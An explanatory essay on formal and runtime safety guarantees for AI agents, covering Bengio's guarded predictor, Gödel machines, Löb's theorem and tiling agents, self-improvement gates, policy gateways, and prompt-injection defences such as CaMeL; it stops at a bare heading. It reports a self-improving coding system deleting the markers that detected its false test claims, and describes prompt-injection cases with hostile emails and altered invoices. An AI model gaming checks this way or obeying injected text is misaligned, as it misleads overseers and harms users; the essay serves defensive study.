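The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio would prefer at least the most powerful component of an AI system to have no goals. In a 2026 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he said that "if we can bake honesty into AI, we can get safety". *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a formal argument.

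The predictor receives a statement and some context and returns a probability. Its target is the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities obtained by starting with a broad set of hypotheses and updating them on a fixed body of data. The predictor is "honest" if its answer depends only on the evidence and the starting assumptions, not on the effects of giving that answer, though an honest predictor can still be wrong.

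Labels in the data separate facts from claims. For example, the data record as a fact that the Flat Earth Society stated in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward, and the predictor assigns a separate probability to the claim itself. Bengio and colleagues hope that this separation will keep the predictor from imitating the people it reads about, including their wish to survive. They also forbid any training signal that rewards or selects a predictor for the consequences of using its answers, which rules out ordinary reinforcement learning from human approval.

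A guardrail, written as ordinary code, checks each of the predictor's answers before releasing it. It uses the predictor to estimate how much releasing the answer would raise the probability of a harm that the designers have specified, and it withholds the answer if the increase reaches a set limit. If the system needs to act as an agent, the agentic part is also code that people can inspect.

The central theorem concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one that would raise the odds of the harm too far even behind the guardrail. Imagine sorting all possible predictors into bands by how far they are from the honest target. R is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band before training begins, and C is the most that training can multiply that fraction. Then at every step of training:

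probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

If R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the probability would be at most one in a million. The proof is short because a bound that holds within every band also holds for all of them together. Showing that C and R are small is difficult, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can compute either directly in practice.

Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In their illustration, the predictor screens a mental-health chatbot's replies, and harming a hundred users would take a hundred wrongly approved replies to each. If each error had a 1% chance and all were independent, the chance of all ten thousand would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The theorem does not assume independence, but this figure depends on it almost entirely. A single flaw, such as overlooking slow psychological harm,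 could cause all ten thousand errors, and if one predictor in a hundred had that flaw, R would be at least one in a hundred. A neural network uses many of the same weights for all its answers, so a single flaw is likely to affect many of them.

An untrained predictor can be worse. If it answers "one half" to every question, the guardrail finds no difference between releasing a reply and withholding it, and approves everything a harmful chatbot writes. Nobody would deploy this predictor, but it still affects the bound because R is the worst fraction in any band. One band full of such predictors makes the bound useless. A version in the paper's appendix treats each band separately and is less affected by this problem.

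The argument that C is small is better. If training includes no signal about consequences, it could favour the dangerous predictors in a band only by accident. Bengio and colleagues suggest testing the whole argument by searching narrow bands for dangerous predictors. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, though finding none would not prove it.

The full safety argument also assumes that a perfectly honest predictor would be safe behind the guardrail. This isn't guaranteed, because many small risks can add up. Suppose each release may raise the natural logarithm of the odds of harm by 0.01, and a thousand releases do. If the increases add, the odds grow about 22,000 times, and a one-in-a-million danger becomes a 2% one.

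Bengio and colleagues say their result does not cover honest mistakes due to missing data, misuse by people, rigged starting assumptions or data, hostile queries, agents built on top of the predictor, or interactions between several predictors. It also does not show that the data are good enough for even an ideal predictor to recognise every relevant danger. A network might also hold beliefs that it cannot express in words, a problem they say they have only partly solved. They specify what the labelling of data must achieve but give no finished algorithm for it, and they have not yet tested the theory on a trained predictor.

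### Predictions that change what they predict

A predictor can influence the world through its answers, so one trained for accuracy might learn to make the world more predictable, for example by giving self-fulfilling forecasts. Bengio and colleagues reply to this objection that their training uses a fixed set of past data, so a predictor gains nothing in training from changing the future. Developers may train a later version on records of what happened after a release, but only as ordinary evidence. They may not choose between versions by how well each performed in use. Commercial developers routinely choose this way, so the rule would constrain them.

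The system's answer can also affect the outcome it predicts. Suppose a bank has a 5% chance of failing if the published forecast is below 50%, but a 90% chance if the forecast is higher, because depositors will panic. Forecasts of 5% and 90% would then both be accurate once published. In Bengio and colleagues' design, the predictor treats publication as an event and estimates what would follow from each possible forecast. The code around it then chooses among the forecasts that would be accurate, using explicit rules such as preferring the least harmful. This choice still affects the bank's future, but people can audit it.

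Sometimes any forecast the code publishes will be wrong. This happens if a forecast of 50% or more would prompt a rescue and cut the risk to 10%, while a lower one would leave it at 80%. The proposal allows the code to choose the number closest to the resulting risk, which here is just under 50%. Withholding the forecast might leave the bank without a rescue, though it seems more honest.

Bengio and colleagues also try to define mathematically what it means to have no stake in the future. Roughly, if two futures are mirror images and equally likely given the past, swapping them should make no difference to training. They illustrate this with a number that moves up or down at random and is more likely to move up if the predictor says it will. A predictor that respects the symmetry between up and down cannot steer the number toward +5 from both sides, because it would have to pull equally toward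 −5. But it can hold the number near zero, which is its own mirror image, so the definition rules out only some kinds of steering.

### From the ideal agent to the trained one

Hadfield-Menell's robot calculates expected values from explicit beliefs about what its owner wants. A language model may say that it is unsure and wait for approval without making any such calculation, perhaps because its training rewarded that behaviour. The theorem gives no reason to expect that such a model will also wait in situations unlike those in its training.

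Nayebi's theorems allow for imperfect learning, but they require the learned scores to be nearly right for every possible history. Developers usually measure average error, which is a much weaker standard. A learned score could be exactly right on 9,999 histories and off by one point on the ten-thousandth, and its mean squared error would be only 0.0001. An agent that searches for the highest score may select that history. To rule out such errors, a verifier would have to account for the network's response to every input, which is rarely feasible for a large network.

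Bengio and colleagues assume that their predictor approaches the honest target as training continues. Even if it does, the predictor people use will still fall short of that target, and their safety will depend on which errors remain.

A lock on the attic, like the gate on payments, would not depend on the goals the robot had learned. But it would not stop the robot from telling the owner that there are no letters in the attic.

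## Keeping guarantees when an agent changes itself

A robot that can edit its own program could also remove the lock, or even replace the goals that a proof covered. A proof applies only to the version of the program it describes. If the payment agent rewrote itself to run faster and changed the gate's "and" to "or", the old proof would not apply to the new program.

The owner could keep the gate where the agent cannot edit it, or verify every new version before it runs, as long as somebody outside the agent can keep up with its changes. A more ambitious plan is to prove in advance that the agent will adopt only versions that keep the rule. The property to prove is that the agent follows the rule and builds only successors that have this same property. If the first version has the property, so does every later one. Yudkowsky had something like this in mind when he argued that long proofs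 can be as reliable as short ones. The difficulty is how the agent should judge a successor, particularly one cleverer than itself.

### The Gödel machine

The best-known design for a machine that proves its own rewrites correct is in *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003). Schmidhuber named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed how formulas can refer to themselves. The machine's initial software consists of an ordinary program for dealing with the world, which need not be very good, and a proof searcher. The proof searcher starts from axioms that describe the hardware, the rewards and costs, what the designers know about the environment, and the initial software itself.

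The proof searcher runs small programs that build proofs line by line, using instructions that cannot insert a false step. These programs also write candidate rewrites of the machine's software. When one of them proves that making a rewrite now would bring higher utility than leaving the software as it is, the machine makes the rewrite. A rewrite may replace any of the software, including the proof searcher.

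"Leaving the software as it is" includes everything the searcher might still find. Suppose the machine has 1,000 hours left and earns one point an hour. A rewrite would double its earnings but delete the searcher to free some memory, so it is worth 2,000 points. Suppose also that the searcher, if kept, would need another 100 hours to find a rewrite that earns three points an hour. Waiting is then worth 100 × 1 + 900 × 3 = 2,800 points, so if the axioms are true, no proof that the first rewrite is better can exist. If the first rewrite kept the searcher, it would be worth 100 × 2 + 900 × 3 = 2,900 points, and the machine could adopt it. Schmidhuber therefore calls the machine's rewrites globally optimal, given its axioms and resources.

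He acknowledges that the machine must ignore any improvement whose value it cannot prove, either because the axioms are too weak or because it runs out of time. In a complicated world, that could be nearly all improvements. The machine also judges each rewrite by the utility function its designers gave it, so if they built it to steal from pensioners, its rewrites would make it provably better at stealing.

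### MIRI's search for a reliable architecture

A proof that a rewrite is good has to cover what the new version will do later, including the further rewrites it will adopt because of its own proofs. In their 2014 agenda for MIRI, Soares and Fallenstein made this one of their open problems. They were looking for an agent architecture that would reliably pursue whatever objectives people gave it, even in situations that its programmers had never imagined. They divided the work into three parts:

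- highly reliable agent designs, so that the agent pursues the goals it has;
- error tolerance, so that programmers can still correct their mistakes, which includes the work on corrigibility;
- value specification, so that the goals are good ones.

Soares and Fallenstein thought that testing could not establish the first of these. They gave an example from 2002, in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The algorithm turned the tracks on the circuit board into a radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. It would never have found this solution in a simulation that contained only the parts its designers thought relevant.

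Soares and Fallenstein wanted a theory like the one behind computer chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because the position on the board does not determine the next move. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that searches the tree of all possible moves and replies. Nobody can build the whole tree, but the description explains what practical chess programs are approximating. Soares and Fallenstein conceded that engineers often succeed before the theory exists, but argued that this would be too dangerous with machines more intelligent than people.

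They split reliable design into four topics: how an agent should model a world that contains it, how it should choose between actions, how it should reason about facts it has not had time to work out, and how it should reason about agents more intelligent than itself. They left out program verification because many people were already working on it. For value specification, they proposed that machines learn values from examples and ask about ambiguous cases. If the training examples show happy people as good and suffering people as bad, a machine might learn to build simple animatronic figures that imitate happiness.

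The fourth topic is Vingean reflection, named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who stressed how hard it is to predict the behaviour of anything smarter than oneself. Verification might ensure that a military drone obeys its rules of engagement, but an AI general running a whole war will devise strategies that nobody listed in advance. If an agent could predict everything its successor would do, the successor would not be any smarter. The agent therefore needs a more abstract argument to trust its successor, such as "my successor reasons as I do, and my reasoning is sound, so its reasoning is sound too".

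### The Löbian obstacle

In a 2013 draft, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff showed why an agent that relies on formal logic cannot use this argument. ("Tiling" means that a property repeats from one version of an agent to the next, as tiles repeat across a floor.)

Let T be the agent's theory, meaning its axioms and rules of inference, and let □φ stand for "T proves φ". The agent takes an action only if T proves that the action is safe. The agent is considering building a smarter successor that uses the same theory and follows the same rule.

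1. The agent cannot list the successor's actions, but it knows that the successor will take an action b only if T proves "b is safe".
2. It wants to conclude that any action the successor takes will in fact be safe.
3. To get from "T proves that b is safe" to "b is safe", it needs the principle □φ → φ, where φ is "b is safe", for every possible b. In words, if T proves that an action is safe, then it is safe.
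4. The agent does all its reasoning in T, so T itself has to prove this principle.

A theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 makes the fourth step impossible. It applies to any theory that has a definite list of axioms and enough arithmetic to describe its own proofs. With ⊢ for "proves", it states:

if T ⊢ □φ → φ, then T ⊢ φ

T can prove "if T proves φ, then φ is true" only when T can already prove φ. So if T proved this principle for "b is safe", whatever the action b, it would also prove that every action is safe, including sending all the money to a fraudster, and the agent would approve anything. If T proved the principle for all statements, it would prove that 0 = 1, so no consistent theory of this kind can prove the principle for every statement.

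The proof of Löb's theorem uses a self-referential sentence ψ that means "if T proves ψ, then φ". Assume that T proves □φ → φ.

1. If T proves ψ, then T proves "if T proves ψ, then φ", because that is what ψ means.
2. Whenever T proves ψ, it can also prove that it does. Combining this with step 1, T proves φ. So □ψ → □φ, and all of this reasoning can take place inside T.
3. By assumption □φ → φ, so T proves □ψ → φ.
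4. But □ψ → φ is just ψ. So T proves ψ.
5. T therefore also proves □ψ, and by step 3 it proves φ.

The argument does not depend on T being about arithmetic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that the usual logics of knowledge and belief support the same steps, and become inconsistent once they allow sentences that refer to themselves. Most models of agents in game theory, computer science and philosophy use one of these logics. The paper also proposes two alternatives that avoid the problem.

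If the payment agent's successor has the same two-condition gate, the agent can read the gate and prove that the successor pays only approved recipients, without relying on anything the successor will prove. Löb's theorem is an obstacle only when the successor's safety depends on proofs it has not found yet. Unfortunately, this is the normal situation for an agent that decides by proving things and builds a successor to prove more of them.

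### Ten theories and nine successors

A sound theory cannot prove that all its own theorems are true, but a stronger theory can prove this about it. From a sound theory T₁, we can form T₂ by adding the axiom that whatever T₁ proves is true, form T₃ by adding the same axiom about T₂, and continue up to T₁₀. An agent that uses T₁₀ can approve a successor that uses T₉, because T₁₀ proves that T₉'s theorems are true. That successor can approve one that uses T₈, and so on down to T₁.

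The agent that uses T₁ has no lower theory to give a successor, so ten levels allow only nine successors. Starting from T₁₀₀₀ would allow more, but each successor could still prove less than its parent, even though the changes are meant to improve the agent. Logicians can also extend the hierarchy past all the finite levels, but every descending chain of successors still ends after a finite number of steps.

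Another approach restricts the agent's surroundings instead of the number of successors. Fallenstein and Soares proved in 2014 that certain agents can keep approving successors like themselves without limit if they can first prove that their environment has some convenient properties. *Tiling agents in causal graphs* (Soares, 2014) shows that these properties hold for one class of causal graphs, which are diagrams of what influences what. However, a real agent would seldom be able to prove such things about its surroundings.

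Too much trust in successors can be as bad as too little. In 2013 Yudkowsky described an example he called the procrastination paradox. An agent has to press a button, on any day, and it may wait as long as it can prove that the button will eventually be pressed. Suppose it fully trusts tomorrow's version of itself. It reasons that tomorrow's version will either press the button or wait because it has proved that a later version will press it. Either way the button gets pressed, so today's version waits. Every later version reasons the same way, so none of them presses the button.

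### Logical induction

An agent might avoid Löb's theorem by requiring high confidence rather than proof. Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that the theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. But Soares and Fallenstein report that many of the same obstacles also appeared in early logics that mixed proof and probability.

Standard probability theory also cannot represent the agent's uncertainty about what follows from facts it already knows. Soares and Fallenstein imagine a box containing a complicated machine that drops a ball into one of two chutes. Someone who knows exactly how the machine is built may still not know which chute the ball will come out of, because working it out would take too long. Standard probability theory assumes that anyone who knows the design also knows all its consequences. Similarly, an agent that has read every line of its successor's program may still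 not know what the program will do.

In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI published *Logical Induction*, a theory of how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. It treats each probability as the price of a share that pays a dollar if the statement is true, so a price of 30 cents means a probability of 30%. The prices are acceptable if no trader who calculates reasonably quickly can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

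The market might price statements of the form "this digit of π is a 7" for digits that nobody has computed yet. If it kept the price at 30 cents, a trader could sell a share in each statement and gain an average of about 20 cents per share, because about one digit in ten is a 7. To prevent this, the price has to settle near 10 cents. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) describes the older standard of rationality as requiring that no bookmaker could ever construct a set of bets that was sure to beat you. A bookmaker who has done more calculation than you can always construct such a set, so the new standard requires only that your beliefs are not *easily* beaten.

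Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a reasoner with beliefs of this kind comes to trust its own later beliefs. Roughly, when the reasoner supposes that it will later give a statement a probability above 90%, it already gives the statement a probability of about 90% or more under that supposition. This resembles the trust that Löb's theorem rules out for T, but it causes no contradiction because it concerns degrees of belief and holds only approximately, in the long run.

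Logical induction's guarantees hold only in the long run, which is a serious limitation because a logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything. The published algorithm is also far too slow to use. Logical induction is a theory of what to believe, but a guarantee about an agent's successors also requires a theory of what to do.

### Agents that would not want to change

Abram Demski, a former MIRI researcher, has worked on this second part. By the definition he and his co-authors use, one agent trusts another if it would not choose to modify the other given the chance. An agent whose future versions all pass this test has no motive to remove its own safeguards.

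Many ordinary decision rules fail the test. Demski and colleagues use a puzzle in which a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the agent $100, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid after heads. Before the toss, an agent that would pay has an expected gain of ½ × 100 − ½ × 10 = $45. Once the coin has landed heads, paying only loses the agent $10, so an agent that decides from its current knowledge will refuse. Before the toss, such an agent would therefore want to rewrite itself into one that pays. Anyone who had proved something about its original decision rule would then need a new proof.

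Wei Dai's updateless decision theory removes this motive. The agent does whatever it would have wanted to commit to before it learned how the coin fell, so it pays without needing to be rewritten. Demski and colleagues proved that an agent which chooses its entire policy this way, all at once, never strictly prefers to modify itself. They assume a "fair" world, in which results depend on the agent's behaviour and not on how it computes its decisions. They do not find the theorem very satisfying, because an agent that has settled every later decision in advance does not need to trust a successor's judgement.

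Demski and colleagues' main theorem reaches the same conclusion for an agent that makes one decision at a time and does not know what it will decide later, but it needs stronger assumptions. A self-modification may change the agent's response to only one observation and may not set off further modifications, which rules out the wholesale rewriting a Gödel machine does. The agent must also judge the value of its best later choice as accurately as if it already knew the choice. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move, and admit that this assumption nearly violates the requirement they took from Vinge. They call their results mathematical sketches.

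Daily Alignment's *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* relaxes the chess-move assumption. If the agent's estimate of its later choice is wrong by at most ε, no self-modification will look more than ε better to it. If ε is two points, removing a safeguard could still look one point better than keeping it, and the agent would remove it. The error therefore has to shrink toward zero as the agent learns, for every possible self-modification at once.

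Even the original theorem allows an agent to make changes to itself that it is indifferent to, so the theorem gives no reason to expect a safeguard to survive if it doesn't affect the agent's expected utility. Like Schmidhuber's theorem, it also protects bad goals just as well as good ones.

Very few people work on these problems. When Demski advertised for help in *Seeking Collaborators* in late 2024, he knew of nobody else still working on tiling. He had by then lost interest in the approach based on Löb's theorem, because he expected probabilistic results to be strong enough and to need solutions that looked less suspicious. A commenter suggested assuming instead that some top level of the system stays fixed while everything below it improves. Demski doubted that this would be enough for systems whose inner workings nobody understands, since they might contain agents with their own views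 about self-improvement.

In his January 2026 *Understanding Trust Project Update*, Demski described a second paper, *Communication & Trust*, as an incremental improvement. The first paper treated self-modifying actions as a separate class whose effects were certain. In the second, any action might disrupt the agent's own computation, which is more realistic for a program running on physical hardware. The page *Abram Demski* from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, describes a further project with two logical inductors, one representing the progress of human science and philosophy and the other the progress of AI. The aim is to find out when the first should trust the second. This is closer to the question people face with AI systems, but the work has not yet produced much advice that an engineer could follow.

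### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Engineers who wanted to build self-improving agents in the meantime gave up on proofs. Zhang, Hu and colleagues argue in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) that in practice nobody can prove that a change to an AI system is beneficial. For example, a new testing tool that sounds useful may confuse an agent whose language model is used to something else. Their system instead tries each change and measures the result.

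It starts with a single coding agent, made of a language model and some Python code that lets the model run commands and edit files. The model itself never changes. In each round, the system:

1. picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring;
2. has the parent study the logs of its own test runs and propose a new feature;
3. has the parent add the feature to a copy of its own code;
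4. tests the new agent on ten programming tasks, then on more if it does well;
5. adds it to the archive if it can still edit code.

Low-scoring agents stay in the archive because their features may become useful later. Two ancestors of the best agent on SWE-bench, a set of real faults in Python software, scored worse than their own parents. After 80 rounds over about two weeks, the system had given itself tools for viewing part of a file and replacing a single passage. It had also learned to make several attempts at a task and choose the best. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved. Polyglot is a benchmark in several programming languages.

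| Test | First agent | Best agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| SWE-bench, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the model | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench, with o3-mini as the model | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench, agent developed on Polyglot | 20.0% | 24.5% |
| Polyglot | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Polyglot, agent developed on SWE-bench | 14.2% | 28.9% |

The results with other models and on the other benchmark are the most convincing, because the system had not selected agents for those conditions. Selection did inflate some scores. The best agent solved 38.0% of the 50 Polyglot tasks used during the search but only 30.7% of the full benchmark, as one would expect from picking the highest of many noisy results. Zhang and colleagues also tested one version without self-improvement, in which the first agent wrote every modification, and another without the archive. Both did worse than the full system.

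The experiments ran in isolated environments with time limits, and Zhang and colleagues found no sign of malicious behaviour, but they did find cheating. In a separate test, according to The Decoder, a technology news site, the system worked on a common fault in which an agent claims to have run tests it never ran. It developed some real countermeasures, but in other cases it removed the markers the researchers used to detect false claims, which improved the score without fixing the fault.

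A proof requirement would not have prevented this. If the utility function counts detected false claims, then deleting the detector provably increases utility, and a Gödel machine with that function could make the same rewrite with a valid proof. A detector that the agent could not edit would have helped. Agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine were already unable to change how the system maintained the archive or chose parents. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a future version might also have an unmodifiable part that evaluates the rest and can halt it.

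### What a gate can guarantee

In the Darwin Gödel Machine and many other systems, an agent proposes a change and an automatic gate accepts or rejects it. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that if the agent may propose any program, no such gate can accept every real improvement and reject everything else.

Suppose a program is good if it outputs 1 and bad otherwise, and the current program outputs 0. Somebody proposes a new program that contains a copy of the gate and runs it on the new program's code. If the gate accepts, the new program outputs 0, so the gate has accepted a change that is no improvement. If the gate rejects, the new program outputs 1, so the gate has rejected an improvement. Letting the gate use randomness does not help, even if it only has to be right two-thirds of the time. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that the mathematics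 is old and present their contribution as a precise model of gates and proposals. They have also checked their main theorems in Lean.

The theorem allows a gate that never accepts a bad change, as long as it also rejects some good ones. Schmidhuber's machine is a gate of this kind. Moser and colleagues show that a gate can achieve both aims if it judges programs by a test of limited length and considers a limited number of proposals, but the guarantee then applies only to the test. They construct a series of changes that each raise the test score and lower the true score. For example, if a test covers only an agent's first hour of work, each new version could gain one point in that hour and lose two later in the day. After ten updates, the agent would score ten points higher on the test and ten points lower overall.

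Some researchers have looked for something between proof and a bare test score. In *SGM* (2025), short for Statistical Gödel Machine, the gate accepts a change only when statistical evidence of improvement is strong enough, and it divides a fixed error budget among its decisions. Suppose the designers will tolerate a 5% chance of ever adopting a false improvement. They could allow a 2.5% chance of error in the first decision, 1.25% in the second, and half the previous amount in each one after that. The total would never exceed 5%, however many decisions follow.

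Unlike the hierarchy of ten theories, this budget never runs out, though later decisions need more evidence. With a standard statistical bound, the tenth decision would need about 2.7 times as many test cases as the first to detect an improvement of the same size. The guarantee depends on the test cases being a fair sample of the work the agent will do, and it does not include Schmidhuber's comparison with all the rewrites the machine might find later. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (November 2026) seeks the same kind of guarantee.

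Other successors to the Darwin Gödel Machine mainly aim to improve faster. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes, chooses parents by how well all their descendants perform. This recovers a little of Schmidhuber's concern with later rewrites. *Hyperagents* (2026) puts the procedure that writes new versions into the same editable program as the agent, so the system can also improve how it improves. That leaves fewer fixed parts to prove theorems about. If somebody proved that the procedure never touches the payment gate, the proof would no longer apply once the system rewrote the procedure.

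These systems have inherited the Gödel machine's loop, in which a program proposes a change to itself and adopts it only after a check, but the check is now a benchmark or a statistical test. People also rely on such checks when they use AI to help build a new language model. The successor is a new set of weights, and nobody has published a proof that a large model keeps its predecessor's safety properties. MIRI's theorems have had even less influence on this work, because they are about agents that reason in explicit logic or maximise an explicit utility, and developers do not build language models that way.

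Proofs could still be useful for the parts that do not change. Engineers could prove that nothing the agent writes can alter the evaluator, the isolated environment or the gate, and the proof would hold for every later version of the agent. In the Darwin Gödel Machine's case, this protection would have kept the markers in place, though an agent might still have learned to word its false claims so that the detector missed them.

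## Checking an agent's actions as it runs

The most common way to put firm limits on a language-model agent is to place a runtime monitor, such as the two-condition gate on payments, between the model and its tools, without verifying the model itself. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, says this approach works at scale only if the rules are easier to reason about than the agent's behaviour. They usually are, since a rule may be three lines long and the model has billions of weights.

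### One payment through the gate

Suppose a clerk asks the payment agent to settle an invoice for $600 from a supplier called Alder.

1. The language model reads the invoice and decides to propose a payment.
2. It writes the proposal as a structured call, which names a tool and gives a value for each field: tool "pay", recipient "Alder", amount 600, invoice 7.
3. The gate intercepts the call and looks up any other facts it needs, such as whether Alder is on the approved list.
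4. It puts these values into the rules and works out whether they allow the payment.
5. If they do, it forwards the call to the bank. If they don't, it returns a refusal, and the values in the call show which condition failed.

The gate checks only the fields and the facts it looks up, so it never has to interpret the model's reasons, however persuasive they are. If the model misreads the invoice and proposes $900, the gate will also allow that, as long as $900 is under the limit.

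Amazon released a gateway of this kind in March 2026. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) explains that teams can write rules in ordinary language, which software converts into Cedar, a formal language for permissions. The gateway allows a request only if at least one rule permits it and none forbids it, so it refuses any request the rules don't cover.

To check a single call, the gate only has to evaluate the rules for one set of values, which takes no theorem-proving. Proof is useful earlier, when the owner wants to know what the rules allow in every case. Suppose one rule permits payments under $1,000 to approved recipients, and the customer-service department has added another that permits refunds under $50. The owner uses a verifier to search for a request that the rules allow even though the recipient is not approved, and it finds a $20 refund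 to a stranger. Each rule looked reasonable alone, but the refund is allowed because a request has to satisfy only one of them.

The owner may decide that small refunds to strangers are fine. If not, the owner can add a rule that forbids every payment to an unapproved recipient. The gate then allows a payment only if the first or second rule permits it and the recipient is approved, so the verifier finds no counterexample. The verifier will still find none if other departments add permit rules later, because those rules can't override the prohibition.

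A theorem about the rules becomes a guarantee about payments only if every payment goes through the gate. One way to ensure this is to keep the bank password from the agent. Strands Agents' *The Strands toolkit* describes Strands Box, an isolated environment in which the agent holds only a placeholder for each password. The gateway replaces the placeholder with the real password as an approved request leaves, so an agent that reached the bank by another route could not log in.

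### Two payments and one limit

Suppose the owner meant the $1,000 limit to cap a whole day's spending. Alder sends two invoices for $600 each, and the agent proposes to pay one in the morning and the other in the afternoon. Each payment is under $1,000, so the gate allows both, and the day's total is $1,200.

Rewording the rule would not help. As InfoQ (2026) explains, Cedar evaluates each request without regard to earlier events and always gives the same answer to the same request. That makes its decisions easy to audit, but the two requests differ only in invoice number, so a rule about recipients and amounts must allow both or refuse both.

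The gate needs to keep track of earlier payments, which it can do with a running total T that starts each day at zero. It allows a payment of amount a only if T + a is at most 1,000, and it adds each allowed payment to T. The first payment brings T to 600. The second would bring it to 1,200, so the gate refuses it. T starts below the cap and no allowed payment takes it above the cap, which proves that the day's total stays within $1,000 however many payments the agent proposes.

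Amazon has since extended its gateway to enforce rules that can depend on what the agent has already done. These rules are written in Dogwood, an extension of Cedar documented in AWS's *Temporal policies*. A rule can require that some event happened within a given period, or that a condition has held since some event. It can also count events or add up their values, which the spending cap requires.

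One example in the documentation allows an agent to sell shares only if an approval for the same stock and the same number of shares was given in the previous hour. This stops an agent from using an approval for 100 shares to sell 1,000. But the rule doesn't use up the approval, so on its own it would let the agent sell 100 shares twice within the hour. The owner would need a second rule that counted the sales. A sample rule for Strands Box has a similar gap. It lets a coding agent publish its work only if the tests passed within the last hour, but the agent may have changed the code since then.

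The gateway's memory is also limited. It covers one session, which is a series of requests that share an identifier supplied by the program calling the gateway. AWS warns that a new session starts a new count. No condition can cover more than the past 24 hours, and changing the history-based rules ends any open sessions, so the agent must start again with an empty history. The spending cap therefore applies only per session. The rule "never pay the same invoice twice" becomes "never pay it twice in one session within 24 hours", so a supplier that sends the same invoice again next month may be paid twice. An owner who wants the full rule has to enforce it in the payment system, which keeps permanent records.

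### Checking the plan before it starts

Even a gate that records every past action can block an action too late. Suppose an agent has $1,000 to book a trip. It buys a non-refundable flight for $700 and then finds that the cheapest hotel costs $400. The gate blocks the hotel booking, so the agent stays within its budget, but the owner is left with a flight and no hotel. Checking the whole plan would have revealed the problem before the agent spent anything.

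In *Guardians of the Agents*, a 2025 article in the magazine ACM Queue, the computer scientist Erik Meijer proposed requiring an agent to prove its plan safe before carrying out any of it. This applies the idea behind proof-carrying code to plans, so the checker does not have to trust the agent.

Meijer's main example is an assistant that summarises its owner's email. One message contains an instruction for the assistant to send the summary to a stranger. Language models do not reliably distinguish instructions from the material they are working on, so the assistant may obey. Security researchers call this prompt injection. A monitor could block the outgoing message, but Meijer objects that by then the assistant has read the private mail and some harm may have been done.

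In Meijer's design, the model writes the complete plan before it sees any email: fetch the messages, summarise them, and show the summary to the owner. The plan refers to the messages by a name, as a program refers to a variable. A hostile message cannot add a step because the plan is already complete. It could still distort the summary, and Meijer relies on conventional filters to guard against that.

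The plan itself might contain a harmful step, for instance because somebody hid instructions in a tool's description. A checker therefore compares the plan with rules such as "nothing from the fetched email may go into a message to an address outside the company". It follows each piece of data through the plan. If it finds a path from the mailbox to an outside address, it rejects the plan, with that path as the counterexample.

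Another of Meijer's examples shows how easily a rule can be too weak. A user asks an agent to delete two text files, foo.txt and bar.txt, and the agent plans to delete every text file in the folder, which takes only one step. This plan satisfies a specification that requires only that the two files be gone, so the specification must also require that all other files remain. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes named this difficulty the frame problem in 1969. A description of an action must cover everything the action leaves unchanged as well as what it changes.

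In Meijer's worked examples, the agent supplies only the plan and other software checks it, although he writes of agents that generate proofs. The strength of the result depends on that software. He suggests Dafny's verifier, but also CodeQL and Semgrep, which programmers use to find faults in code. These two tools can miss faults, so a clean result from them is weaker than a proof.

He reports no experiments, and acknowledges that nobody has formally measured how planning in advance affects an agent's usefulness. He expects it to help, because models seem to reason better when they write a plan as code. The effect probably depends on the task. A plan can allow for facts that the agent does not know yet. For the trip, the plan could have the agent look up the prices of the flight and the hotel, and buy both only if the total is at most 1,000. A verifier can prove that this plan stays within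 budget whatever the prices are, as long as neither changes before the agent pays. But if the owner says "do whatever my accountant's latest email asks", the model cannot write a useful plan until it has read the email, by which point the email can influence the plan.

Meijer therefore keeps a runtime monitor for whatever nobody can check in advance, such as a last-minute rise in a hotel's price.

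### CaMeL

Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues built and tested a similar system, CaMeL, which they described in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It uses two language models. One receives the user's request but none of the untrusted material, and writes a short program to carry it out. The other reads emails, web pages and documents but has no access to tools, and can only extract values, such as a date or an account number, and return them to the program.

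This separation protects the steps of the program, but the values it uses may still be false. Suppose the owner tells the payment agent to pay the invoice that Alder emailed yesterday, but a fraudster has altered the account number on it. The program correctly finds the invoice, extracts the account number and prepares a payment to the fraudster.

CaMeL deals with this by running the program on an interpreter that records where each value came from and who may see it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these records against the owner's rules. If a rule requires account numbers to come from the approved list, the interpreter refuses the payment because its record shows that this number came from an email. It can do this without detecting anything suspicious in the invoice.

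Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking and travel tasks in which some of the material contains hostile instructions. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an agent without its protections. That loss of seven percentage points seems acceptable for an agent that handles money, though the loss could be larger on tasks that depend more heavily on what the agent reads.

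The guarantee covers only where data can go. If the fraudster leaves the account number alone and changes $600 to $900, CaMeL will pay the $900 unless a rule requires amounts, too, to come from a more reliable source than an email. Somebody has to write and update these rules, and the guarantee also depends on the interpreter having no bugs.

### Amazon's Greenlight

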